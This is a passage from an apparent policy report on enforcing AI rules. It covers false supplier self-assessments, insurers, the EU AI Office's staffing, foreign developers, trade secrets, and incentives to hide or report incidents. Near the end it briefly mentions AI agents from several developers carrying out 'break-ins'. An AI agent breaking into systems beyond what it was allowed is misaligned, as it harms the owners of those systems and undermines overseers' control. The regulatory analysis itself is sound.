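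Government buyers can use the law as well as the contract to make suppliers comply. The American defence contractor MORSECORP told the Pentagon in 2021 that it had scored 104 out of 110 on a security self-assessment. A consultant it hired later put the score at −142. MORSECORP didn't correct the figure for nearly a year, by which time the government had subpoenaed it. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the case, and a whistleblower received $851,000.

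This example contains nearly everything that the AI laws lack: a number that others can check, a customer who can leave, a reward for the informant, and a penalty linked to the size of the contract. It may be possible to copy it for AI. In December 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to obtain documents from sellers of language models, including a usage policy and a description of the model, system or data, as well as a way for users to report problems. The order mainly aimed to prevent political bias, and it is too new to show whether an agency would drop a seller that broke the terms.

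Insurers also punish false statements. An Illinois electronics manufacturer told its cyber insurer, Travelers, that it required a second proof of identity for remote access. After a ransomware attack, Travelers found that the company mostly had not done so, and in 2022 it asked a court to cancel the policy. The manufacturer agreed to the cancellation.

Early evidence suggests that insurance is not making companies more careful with AI. Verisk, whose standard policy wordings many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that excludes AI has no reason to check how carefully a customer uses it. A few insurers sell cover for AI agents and test the agents first, but whether this makes the agents safer is unknown.

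### The limits of enforcement

The AI Office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Most of the safety unit has a technical background. Forty people can probably read a few frontier developers' replies carefully, but they would struggle to also evaluate every new model. The Office can hire outside experts, but it has to consider any contracts they have had with AI developers in the previous year, and many of the best evaluators have had such contracts.

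The Office also has to trust much of what developers tell it. Supporters of an open letter that Uuk describes, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, point out that the strictest EU duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Without such checks, a developer that understated its computing power might never appear on the list of companies to question.

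**Foreign developers.** According to the European Commission, the rules cover any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. But fines can be hard to collect from companies abroad. Between 2022 and 2024, the Italian, Greek, French and Dutch data protection authorities fined the American facial recognition company Clearview AI about €90 million in total, and Clearview has shown little sign of paying. It has no office or customers in the EU to lose. OpenAI and Anthropic have many customers there, so the Commission's power to restrict a model should worry them more than it would worry a developer that only uploads its weights to a website. For such a developer, the Commission could at most press hosting platforms to remove the files, and copies would remain.

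**Trade secrets.** Developers have fair reason to worry about giving a regulator their weights or source code. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission generally may not disclose business secrets, and its outside experts must follow security procedures. But the Commission can require a company to justify each claim of secrecy, document by document, and can treat the material as non-confidential if the company fails to do so. This is better than the arrangement most embedded evaluators have, in which the company proposes the redactions and usually gets them.

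Strong penalties can also discourage honest reporting. Suppose a California developer breaks its own safety framework, an incident follows, and each violation carries a $1 million fine. If the developer reports the incident, it may have to pay $1 million for breaking the framework. If it hides the incident and has a 10% chance of being discovered, it risks $2 million in fines, including $1 million for failing to report, but the expected amount is only $200,000. Raising both fines tenfold would leave the ratio between these amounts unchanged. A safe harbour that waived the framework fine for developers that report would make reporting the less expensive choice.

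The EU's first cases could teach developers that disclosing incidents makes enforcement more likely. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that may soon face formal proceedings, both published detailed accounts of some of their agents' break-ins. Google did not disclose Gemini's break-ins until a newspaper asked, and none of the reports about the Commission's follow-up questions mentions Google. The Commission can't ignore a serious failure just because the company disclosed it, but it could treat prompt and complete reports as grounds for a much smaller fine. It could announce this before deciding either case and ask developers that disclosed less the same questions.
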